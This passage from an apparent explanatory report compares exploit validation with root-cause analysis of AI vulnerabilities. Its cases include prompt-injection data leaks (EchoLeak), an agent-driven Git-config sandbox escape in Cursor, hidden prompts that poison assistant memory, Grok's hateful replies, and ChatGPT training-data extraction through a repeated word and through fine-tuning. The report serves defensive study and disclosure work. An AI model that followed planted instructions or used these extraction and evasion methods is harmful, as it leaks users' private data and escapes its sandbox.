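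The damage may also come later. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* describes a weakness in the AI code editor Cursor before version 2.5. An agent under an attacker's influence could change the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. Git would then run the attacker's commands outside the agent's sandbox the next time something triggered them. An engineer who watched only the agent's session would see a small change to a settings file and might conclude that the sandbox had contained the agent.

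Some attacks on AI systems target the software that loads a model's weights and answers requests with them, rather than the model's behaviour. Certain file formats can hold program code alongside the weights, and Grzelak and colleagues warn that this code can run automatically when the software loads the file. An attacker could publish such a file and wait for a company to download it. To test a server for this weakness, the engineer makes a model file whose code writes one word to a temporary folder, loads the file on an isolated machine and checks whether the word was written. She doesn't need to send a prompt or use working weights. One fix is to accept only a format such as Safetensors, which stores weights and descriptive data but no executable code.

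Coding assistants can have the same kind of bug. *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, an analysis by the security vendor Phoenix Security, reports that a file with a malicious name could run a command when a programmer opened it through Claude Code's editor function. An engineer could investigate that report without knowing anything about language models.

### When the answer itself does the harm

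In most of these cases, the attack's success depended on the software around the model. If Copilot had displayed its answer as plain text, with no link or image, EchoLeak would have had no route for sending data out, even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

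That kind of repair can't help when the harm comes from what the user reads. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Biased advice about health or money harms the user even if the attacker never steals a file or runs a command.

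The engineer can still show that clicking the button changes the assistant's memory without the user's agreement, and a confirmation step could block that. But a web page might bias a single answer without changing the memory. The software would be working as intended, displaying an answer to the person who asked for it, so somebody would have to judge the answer's content.

### Are these ordinary security violations?

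Some people judge a vulnerability by its outcome, so they think the existing rules for accepting and ranking reports already cover AI. If a stranger obtains a customer's file, the company has lost control of it whether the stranger used a database query or a sentence in an email.

Many vendors seem to agree. Piao and colleagues counted how often disclosure policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI report. Policies accepted problems described as a violated security goal, such as unauthorised access to data, in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same reward scale as for other vulnerabilities. The counts are small, and they show what companies are willing to handle, which depends on cost as well as principle.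 The policies also change quickly. Before launching its March bounty, OpenAI sent AI issues to a separate channel without rewards.

David C makes the opposing argument that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker's input changes a database query, and a web developer can fix this by sending the input separately so that the database never reads it as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they predict the next piece of text from everything they are given, without separating instructions from data. He worries that experienced web engineers will assume prompt injection can be completely fixed because the name sounds familiar.

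The old categories only partly fit EchoLeak. Its official record now classifies it as injection, a class for software that fails to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. That definition fits the link and image that the browser processed. It fits the email poorly, because the email contained plausible English addressed to an employee and had no special characters for a filter to remove. Ravia wants finer categories for this reason. He points out that once engineers had a name for stack overflows, a particular kind of memory error, they could build a defence against them.

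The outcome is enough to decide whether a report is valid and, mostly, how serious it is, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a repair will last. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier Copilot attack, found in February 2024, that used a phishing email and a clickable link to steal data from the inbox. Microsoft fixed it that July, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak followed. Willison, a software developer who wrote about Ravia's report, had seen a dozen products with the same combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The Copilot cases suggest that blocking one way to send data out leaves the rest of the combination in place for the next attacker. They don't prove that prompt injection is unfixable, since two of SearchLeak's three weaknesses were conventional web flaws.

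The engineer should therefore look for a repair that still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. For the email assistant, this could mean that when it drafts a reply to a stranger, it can search only messages that the stranger sent or received. The model could then follow the hidden instruction every time and still have nothing to leak. The engineer can check this by running the search directly, without the model. However, the assistant could no longer use the recipient's other messages to write a better reply, and some customers may have bought it for that ability.

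## How does the model engineer's search for a root cause differ from exploit validation?

The application security engineer can stop once an attack has worked from end to end, but the model engineer has to explain the model's behaviour well enough to predict what happens when somebody changes the system. Limiting the email assistant's search would stop the leak without explaining why the model obeys a stranger's hidden sentence in about one draft in seven. The model engineer still looks for the cause because the company may use the same model in other products that have no search to limit, and the next version of the model may obey more often.

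### Replaying the failure and changing one thing

Companies' published accounts of their own investigations suggest roughly this order of work. The engineer first freezes the failing system. The specialist's logs already contain the model's input and settings for each run, and the engineer adds the version of the serving software, which runs the model and returns its output. He then replays the saved input instead of sending a new email, because a new search might retrieve different messages. If the leak still appears in about 14% of replays, he has a baseline and can rule out the spam filter and the mailbox search as reasons the model followed the email's instructions.

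A replay can fail because the engineer's system differs slightly from the customer's. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in how the coding assistant discarded old reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but it kept doing it at every later turn. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version.

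With a working replay, the engineer changes one thing at a time and keeps everything else fixed:

| What changes | Test on the email assistant | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Delete lines from the system prompt | A line that encourages the model to quote or obey messages |
| Retrieved text | Move or reword the hidden sentence | Whether its position or phrasing matters |
| Tools | Remove a tool's description from the input | A description that invites the unwanted action |
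| Sampling | Lower the temperature | An unlikely choice that randomness makes possible |
| Serving software | Run the same weights and input on other servers | An error in the code that runs the model |
| Model version | Give the same input to the previous version | A change that came from training |

If one of 64 lines in the system prompt causes the leak, the engineer can find it in six rounds by deleting half of the remaining candidates each time. A line that only partly causes the leak takes much longer to find. If deleting a line lowers the leak rate from 14% to 7%, the engineer would need about 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

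Anthropic missed a small effect of this kind. Before releasing Opus 4.7, it added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it.

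When a change stops the failure, the engineer reverses it to see whether the failure returns. Without that check, he could credit his change for an improvement caused by something else, such as a provider's update made around the same time. He then tries variants of the attack that should depend on the same cause, and runs ordinary tasks to see whether the repair has damaged anything.

### Grok's instructions

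In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI, which traced the behavior to an update that added a few lines of outdated instructions to Grok's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

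To find the responsible wording, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

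xAI gave no numbers in this statement, so outsiders can't tell how often the behaviour appeared with each line present, or whether it returned when the company put the lines back. Removing one line at a time can also mislead when several are involved. If any one of the three lines was enough to cause the behaviour, removing only one would have changed nothing. If the behaviour needed all three, removing any one would have looked like a complete cure. Three lines can be present or absent in only eight combinations, so an engineer could test them all.

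The company also claimed more than this experiment could show when it said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*). Ablating the instructions can show that those lines mattered for the model that received them. To show that the model didn't matter, xAI would have had to give the same lines to other models and get the same behaviour. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training had probably contributed. She also reported that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

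### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Faults in serving software are often harder to trace than faults in instructions, because the same weights and prompt may work on one machine and fail on another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. They did not result from an attack and were not known vulnerabilities, but an engineer would investigate a vulnerability in the same software in much the same way.

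The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had consistently bad results while others noticed nothing.

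A change made on 25 August introduced a second fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. (A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit.) Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one of the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They later found a cause: some calculations ran at a higher numerical precision than others, so parts of the system identified different tokens as the most likely. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the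 workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

Removing the workaround exposed another bug that it had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a small piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on Google's TPU chips. Anthropic then switched to an exact method.

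The precision mismatch was real and worth correcting, but the engineers mistook it for the whole explanation. With the workaround still in place, a retest would have passed whether or not the second bug existed. Engineers therefore need to remove any workarounds before they test a permanent fix, preferably on a copy of the system that no customer is using.

Anthropic reversed the faulty change on its Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 models. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that the bug had affected Sonnet 4.

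Limited access to data also slowed the search. Planted secrets are enough for exploit validation, but a model engineer often needs the particular conversation that failed, and Anthropic's privacy rules restricted access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's standard tests also didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

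### Faults that stay with the model

If a fault persists through every change to the surrounding software but disappears with different weights, the engineer looks for the cause in training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The engineer can run the same test on successive checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared, then look at what the model was learning at that point. Usually only the company that trained the model can do this.

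OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. Engineers found that it appeared mostly in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

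OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a training score meant to reward the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words. To find out why "goblin" also appeared without the Nerdy setting, engineers tracked the word through training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, which suggests that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to the others. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own outputs.

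These comparisons make a convincing case for the reward as the root cause, but OpenAI doesn't report the direct test of training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. That test costs far more than deleting a line from a prompt and putting it back, so engineers may often have to settle for weaker confirmation when a behaviour is learned.

Timing also limited the repair. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, so the behavior remains in its weights. The company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to keep the creatures out of its output, and published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants them back.

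Models now do some of this searching. OpenAI used Codex to compare the training outputs. Anthropic gave its models the code changes that had caused Claude Code's forgetfulness, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. That was easier than the original search because the engineers had already worked out which changes to look at.

### Getting training data out of ChatGPT

One attack on ChatGPT led to both a search for a root cause and exploit validation, by two mostly different groups who published more than a year apart. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much of its training text a model could be made to reproduce. This can be a privacy problem because training text collected from the web includes people's names, addresses and phone numbers.

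ChatGPT at first appeared to be safe. The researchers gave the model behind it, GPT-3.5 Turbo, random snippets of text to continue, and only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a passage copied from known web text. The rate was about 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with less chat training.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It usually repeated it several hundred times before producing unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was training data. For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, and the attack produced training text about 150 times as often as the earlier method. They checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

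OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length by checking news articles written after the web text was collected, where they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They doubled that figure to be safe. This method undercounts, since ChatGPT may have learned from pages outside the collection. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, while the automatic method had found 70.

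The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* shows that understanding a strange output can take weeks. One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, but the team didn't recognise the text as training data until 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later.

The work was nearly complete as exploit validation because the attacker needed only paid access, the harm was specific, and other people could repeat the attack. The researchers knew much less about the cause and labelled their explanations as speculation. One was that ChatGPT might have seen the same text many times in training. Another was that repeating a token might act like the special marker that separates documents in training, after which a model learns to ignore the earlier text and start something new.

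They did have some clues. Only words that the model handles as a single token worked. After Turbo Instruct had repeated such a word 250 times, the probability of another repetition fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

The researchers also gave the two GPT-3.5 models the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and asked for the last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages correctly and the Instruct model 75%. Both models had apparently memorised the same text during their initial training on web data, and the later chat training had mostly hidden it. Anyone who tested only the chat model with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

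### Explaining the repeated word

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models with public weights, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2, which let them observe what happened inside the models and interfere with it.

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from itself and the tokens before it, giving more weight to some than to others. Many models give the first token an unusually large share of the weight. Researchers call this an attention sink and think it helps the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 creates the sink when the first attention layer marks the first token and one or two neurons then respond to the mark by giving the token's internal representation very large values.

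LLaMA-2 has no direct indicator of which token is first. Parts of its first attention layer tend to draw on tokens other than the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can draw only on itself. The result therefore differs from any other token's, and later layers can use that difference to detect the first token.

A long run of identical tokens imitates this. Suppose an input has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. In the first layer, attention produces a weighted average of what the tokens contribute, and every copy contributes the same vector $v$, because position affects where attention goes but not what a token contributes. If the scores that determine the weights differ by no more than $C$, the ordinary tokens together receive a weight of at most

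$$\frac{k e^{C}}{k e^{C} + n}$$

With ten ordinary tokens and $C = 2$, this limit is about 42% after 100 copies and 7% after 1,000. As it approaches zero, the average approaches $v$, the layer's output when the token stands alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a version of this result for the whole network. In practice, producing a sink took between 450 repetitions (LLaMA-1) and 4,000 (LLaMA-3).

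The researchers tested whether the neurons caused the large values by setting the neurons' output to zero. The values shrank sharply for both the repeated tokens and the genuine first token. Switching the neurons off would therefore have been a poor repair, because the model needs its normal sink at the first token. Their repair instead records the neuron's value at the second token, where there should be no sink, and imposes it on every later token, leaving the first token's value unchanged.

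The researchers checked three models for side effects using five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Score changes ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. They call the differences negligible, although the repaired Mistral model did slightly worse on all five tests.

The evidence linking repetition, the neurons and the sink is much stronger than the evidence about the leak. Yona and colleagues illustrate their repair with examples but don't give a success rate, and they say it is still unclear how a sink leads to the release of training data. Their main example of a leak is a paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, produced by Pythia, a model with public training data. It would not have counted under the earlier study's rule of 50 matching tokens. Some tokens also failed to produce a sink in LLaMA-2 however often the researchers repeated them.

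No one showed that the explanation holds for ChatGPT itself, either. OpenAI hasn't released the weights, so outsiders couldn't examine its neurons or switch them off. The explanation is plausible, partly because it fits the finding that only single-token words worked. An input that alternates between two tokens doesn't come to resemble either token on its own. Nasr and colleagues had also found that repeated tokens in a LLaMA model came to resemble the marker at the start of a text. But that model, unlike ChatGPT, stopped repeating the token without producing any training data, so the sink can't fully explain the leak.

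### Blocking the exploit or removing its cause

A company could block the original attack by refusing any request to repeat a word many times. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* compares this to stopping SQL injection by rejecting every request that contains "drop table", a command that deletes data. The filter stops that attack, but another command may get through. The researchers saw two underlying weaknesses in ChatGPT: the model had memorised training text, and an unusual prompt could make it stop behaving like a chatbot.

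Yona and colleagues showed how to get around a filter for repeated words. They found groups of tokens that LLaMA-2's first layer handles in the same way. Two tokens from one group, such as "Sch" and "Com", activate the same neurons without any repetition. The researchers designed their repair to cover these inputs too, by acting on the neuron rather than the wording. They didn't measure how often the new inputs extract training data, so they didn't show that the extraction attack works with them.

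A second attack on ChatGPT gives stronger evidence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patch had stopped the repeated-word attack. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to undo some of ChatGPT's chat training. Their strongest version of this attack extracted training text in more than 23% of attempts and needed no repeated word. They expected it to be harder to patch without major changes to the service.

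The two attacks got past the chat training in different ways but relied on the same memorised text. A developer could stop both from revealing sensitive text by making sure the model had memorised none, but this is difficult once training has finished. Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that Pythia models trained on data with duplicates removed had only slightly less extractable text in total.

Blocking an exploit is still often the right first step, because a filter can go live the same day while retraining may take months. But the company should record it as a block and keep the root-cause work open. The engineer can test whether a repair is only a block by trying inputs that share the suspected cause but not the original wording. For the email assistant, deleting the researcher's exact hidden sentence from incoming mail would be a block. The search limit would also work against reworded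 sentences, even though the model would be just as likely to follow them.

### The two jobs compared

| | Exploit validation | Root-cause analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker with stated access cause a stated harm? | Which change removes the failure, and does undoing it bring the failure back? |
| Access needed | The attacker's access, test accounts and logs | Saved inputs, instructions and serving software; for learned faults, also weights, checkpoints and training data |
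| Evidence | Planted or independently verified data in the attacker's hands | Matched runs that differ in one respect |
| Stopping point | The harm occurs once under realistic conditions, with a measured rate if it is intermittent | Removal and restoration both have the expected effect, variants fail and ordinary tasks still work |
| Product | A repeatable attack and a list of the conditions it needs | An explanation and a repair aimed at the cause |
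| Typical mistake | Giving the test attacker too much access, or assuming that the tested attack is the only one | Accepting the first change that makes the symptom disappear |

One person can do both jobs, and each job helps with the other. A reliable exploit gives the model engineer something to replay, and an explanation of the root cause may suggest new attacks, as it did for Yona and colleagues. Engineers can still disagree about when to stop, because the application security engineer may consider a report finished when the model engineer has only just obtained a baseline.

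### When only one of them succeeds

By November 2023, researchers had clearly established the harm from the repeated-word attack but could mostly only guess at its cause. A company in that position should block the attack and tell the people affected without waiting for an explanation. The explanation matters more for working out which other models are vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues had tried the attack on other companies' production models in 2023 and believed that it worked only on ChatGPT, but their later paper reports extracting 23 training examples from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with an attack of the same kind. Without knowing the cause, they could check other models only one at a time.

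A team can also find a fault's root cause without finding evidence that the fault is exploitable. Anthropic explained exactly why some requests reached the wrong servers, but nothing in its account suggests that an attacker could have caused this or benefited from it. Such a fault belongs in the ordinary repair queue unless somebody finds a way to exploit it.

Not finding an exploit is weak evidence of safety if nobody had the means to find one. Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often their new inputs leaked data because it is hard to recognise training text without access to the training set. A model developer's engineers can search their own training data for a suspicious output, so they may quickly settle a case that outsiders have to leave open.

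### Behaviour without a single cause

OpenAI begins its goblin story by saying that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour. One could go further and argue that a learned behaviour has no root cause, since it depends on billions of weights that training adjusted together. Several of these cases partly support this argument. xAI blamed three lines of instructions, Anthropic says its word limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and the ChatGPT leak needed both memorised text and a way around the chat training.

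However, root-cause analysis doesn't require a single cause. If a failure needs two conditions, as with the invoice assistant, the engineer can remove the one that is easier to change or whose removal protects more products. The objection is stronger when every available change lowers the failure rate a little and none brings it near zero. The engineer can then report the size of each effect but can't name a root cause, and the company has to limit the damage with controls outside the model.

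Prompt injection comes close to this situation. David C's explanation that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data accounts for the email assistant's behaviour in general terms, but it is based on how models work rather than on a test that removed and restored the cause. To run that test, an engineer would need an otherwise identical model that did separate the two. The engineer also couldn't just remove the model's tendency to act on the text it reads, because the assistant needs it to answer a customer who writes "please send me the dates".

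The model engineer can still find out what makes the problem better or worse. The specialist's control runs showed that deleting the hidden sentence stops the leak. Changing the system prompt or the model version may raise or lower the 14% rate. In the company's records, he should describe the general cause as understood but still present, and name the search limit as the control that prevents the harm. If another team later gives the assistant a wider search, the old attack could work again without any change to the model.

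## What does the product representative decide about scope and severity?

Limiting the email assistant's search would stop the leak, but customers would get less helpful replies. The engineers can measure the leak and test the repair. The product representative knows how much customers value the wider search and how many use it, and helps decide whether the company treats the behaviour as a vulnerability.

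The word "scope" causes confusion because people use it for both the models, versions, products and users that a vulnerability affects and the problems that a company's policy treats as vulnerabilities. For example, a policy may exclude a chatbot that invents refund rules, even if it misleads every customer, but cover a leak in an abandoned test product that affects nobody.

### What the vulnerability affects

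The engineers proved the leak on a test mailbox with one version of the assistant. The product representative can usually say faster than anyone else where the same weakness might matter.

The product representative starts with what the assistant is supposed to do. The specialist's rule was that a draft must not include content from a message that the draft's recipient never received. But a recruitment firm may have bought the assistant so that replies to candidates can draw on the interviewers' emails. In that case the rule is too strict, and the team should ban such content only when the recipient didn't ask for it. The researcher's attack still breaks this narrower rule.

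He also knows where else the company uses the model and the search. The same combination might run in a phone app and a support-desk product, and customers might reach it through an API. Large developers have even more versions and products to track. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. A fix to the website's software could leave the API and those other products exposed.

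With user numbers, the team can turn a success rate into an estimate of harm. Suppose 200,000 mailboxes use the assistant and 6,000 of them have automatic sending switched on. If an attacker sent one email to each of the 6,000 and all of them got an automatic reply, a 14% success rate would mean about 840 leaks. The specialist's range for the rate, 7% to 26%, gives roughly 420 to 1,560. The true figure could lie outside that range, because real mailboxes differ from the test mailbox and the assistant automatically answers only routine questions. But the team now knows to protect those 6,000 customers first, because in the other 194,000 mailboxes a leak happens only if somebody sends the draft without noticing the extra text.

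The team also needs to know what data customers have connected. If some let the assistant search their shared files, a draft might contain a contract or a salary list. The test mailbox held only email, so the application security engineer would have to test file search separately.

Finally, the representative estimates how each option would affect customers. Turning off the whole assistant would affect all 200,000 mailboxes, while turning off automatic sending would affect 3% of them, and those customers would still get drafts. Limiting the search would make replies worse for everyone and might take weeks to build. He could reasonably recommend turning off automatic sending today and limiting the search in the next release, as long as the team accepts that a careless recipient could still leak something in the meantime.

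### What AI vendors' policies accept

A company also has to tell outside researchers which problems it will handle. The most detailed evidence on how AI vendors do this comes from Piao and colleagues, who collected policies up to August 2025. They started with product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged the entries into a list of 264 companies. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, in search results, on the company's own site and in security.txt, a standard file for publishing a website's security contact.

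The researchers found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 companies, and 48 of these mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled 100 randomly chosen passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

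The researchers found no reporting channel at the other 96 companies, or 36% of the sample. A few may have had one that was hard to locate, but an outsider with a vulnerability to report would have had the same trouble. The share with no channel found ranged from 8% of model providers to 68% of data science and machine-learning platform vendors.

Across the industry sample, 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI. They make up 29% of the vendors with any channel for vulnerability reports, which is a fairer measure of how often companies that already handle such reports have said something about AI.

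Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Share of 264 | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | 9 encourage AI reports and explain their rules, 29 add AI products or attacks to an existing policy, 8 offer a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 have no channel, 7 refuse AI reports |

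Of the vendors labeled "restrictive", 93% had no reporting channel, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that a vendor decided to keep AI reports out. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still be willing to act. Cursor's didn't, yet the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The counts also don't quite agree, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53, but only 48 vendors have policies that mention AI.

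The percentages for particular attacks have a much smaller base because they count mentions in policies. Policies accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, in 9 of 10 mentions, or 90%. The counts given earlier for prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucinations work out to 71%, 27% and 14%, although the paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations. Even if all nine mentions accepting model extraction came from different companies, those companies would be only 19% of the vendors that mention AI and 3% of the sample, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of AI vendors accept reports of model extraction.

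It makes sense for vendors to accept reports of model extraction more readily than reports of hallucination. Model extraction threatens the vendor's own property, and Google gives this as a reason for accepting it. A hallucination may involve no attacker and no security boundary to repair, and Amazon says such problems may have no clear effect on application security. When vendors explained their exclusions, seven said that the behaviour was expected, five that it was hard to reproduce, four that the risk was low and two that they couldn't patch it. An engineer can test whether a behaviour is reproducible, but the product representative has to help decide whether it is expected, because that depends on what the company has promised its customers.

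Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours visible harm over a leak that a company fixes quietly, so the true gap may be smaller. The gap also doesn't mean that a security team should handle offensive answers, but a company that excludes them should give people another place to report them and have someone read the reports.

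### How four large vendors draw the line

Google has had a separate reward programme for AI vulnerabilities since October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme took over AI issues from an older one on product abuse. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google pays most for flaws in its main products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and less for those in products such as AI Studio. The reward therefore depends on the product's importance as well as the technical flaw.

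Press reports disagree about whether Google accepts prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while OODA Loop describes all three as eligible for rewards. Neither seems quite right. In the announcement quoted by TechRadar, Google directs researchers to report jailbreaks and alignment issues through the feedback function in its products. But the kind of bug OODA Loop describes as eligible includes an earlier prompt injection attack, in which a poisoned calendar event could open a victim's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

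In its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google gave more weight to who was harmed than to the attack technique. It accepted prompt injections that affected a victim's account or decisions made about a victim, and excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session.

Microsoft publishes a separate table for rating the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems. One category covers inputs that reliably make a model produce a highly unexpected output. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust how it evaluates and rewards reports.

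OpenAI has changed its position the most. In the policies Piao and colleagues collected, it argued that model security issues don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate vulnerabilities that engineers can fix directly. Its March 2026 bounty accepts some prompt injections, but not jailbreaks.

Anthropic invites reports about safety problems in Claude. Piao and colleagues say the company expanded its bug bounty in the hope that safeguards would improve with time and attention. Google excludes jailbreaks, partly because it may be impossible to prevent them completely. The two companies could agree about the technology and still choose different policies, because a company that has promised its model will refuse dangerous requests may find an incomplete defence worth paying for.

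The email assistant's leak would probably qualify under Google's approach, since the attacker is not the person whose mailbox leaks, but it would fail OpenAI's 50% reproducibility rule. A smaller company that copies a large vendor's policy should check whether it also wants that vendor's exclusions.

### How CVSS and AIVSS rate severity

After accepting a report, a company needs to decide how urgent the problem is. To give it a CVSS score from 0 to 10, the assessor records where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether the victim has to do something, then rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 4.0, the assessor rates these losses separately for the vulnerable system and for other systems that the attack reaches. The separate ratings replace the single "change of scope" answer on which Microsoft and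 NVD disagreed when scoring EchoLeak.

OWASP has developed a second system, AIVSS, for AI agents. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it, because a flaw may do more damage in software that can plan, remember and act. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, variable behaviour, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The formula in version 0.8, from 2026, is

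$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right]\cdot M$$

where $B$ is the CVSS score and $F$ is the sum of the ten factors. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is theoretical. $M$ is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection over several sessions to steer an assistant towards inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does little direct damage. The assistant gets full points for six factors, including lasting memory and opacity, and half a point for autonomy, so $F$ is 6.5. A demonstration exists and there is no effective protection. The calculation is

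$$2.1 + (10-2.1)\times 0.65\times 0.97 = 7.08$$

The result rounds to 7.1, which raises the flaw from low to high severity. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, the company should restrict those abilities, for example by shortening the agent's memory, instead of only patching the flaw. Choosing such restrictions is partly a product decision, because customers may want an assistant that remembers them.

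The example also shows how much scoring depends on judgement. OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as user interaction, which lowers the CVSS score. This is odd because the metric normally concerns action by the victim, as in the dispute over SearchLeak.

AIVSS also makes it harder to tell serious flaws apart. It rates all ten of OWASP's examples as high or critical, with seven critical, compared with three under CVSS. With the factors from the example above, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.1 would rise to 9.7, so the gap between it and the flaw in that example would shrink from seven points to 2.6. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, so a team with seven critical findings can't use the scores to decide which to repair first.

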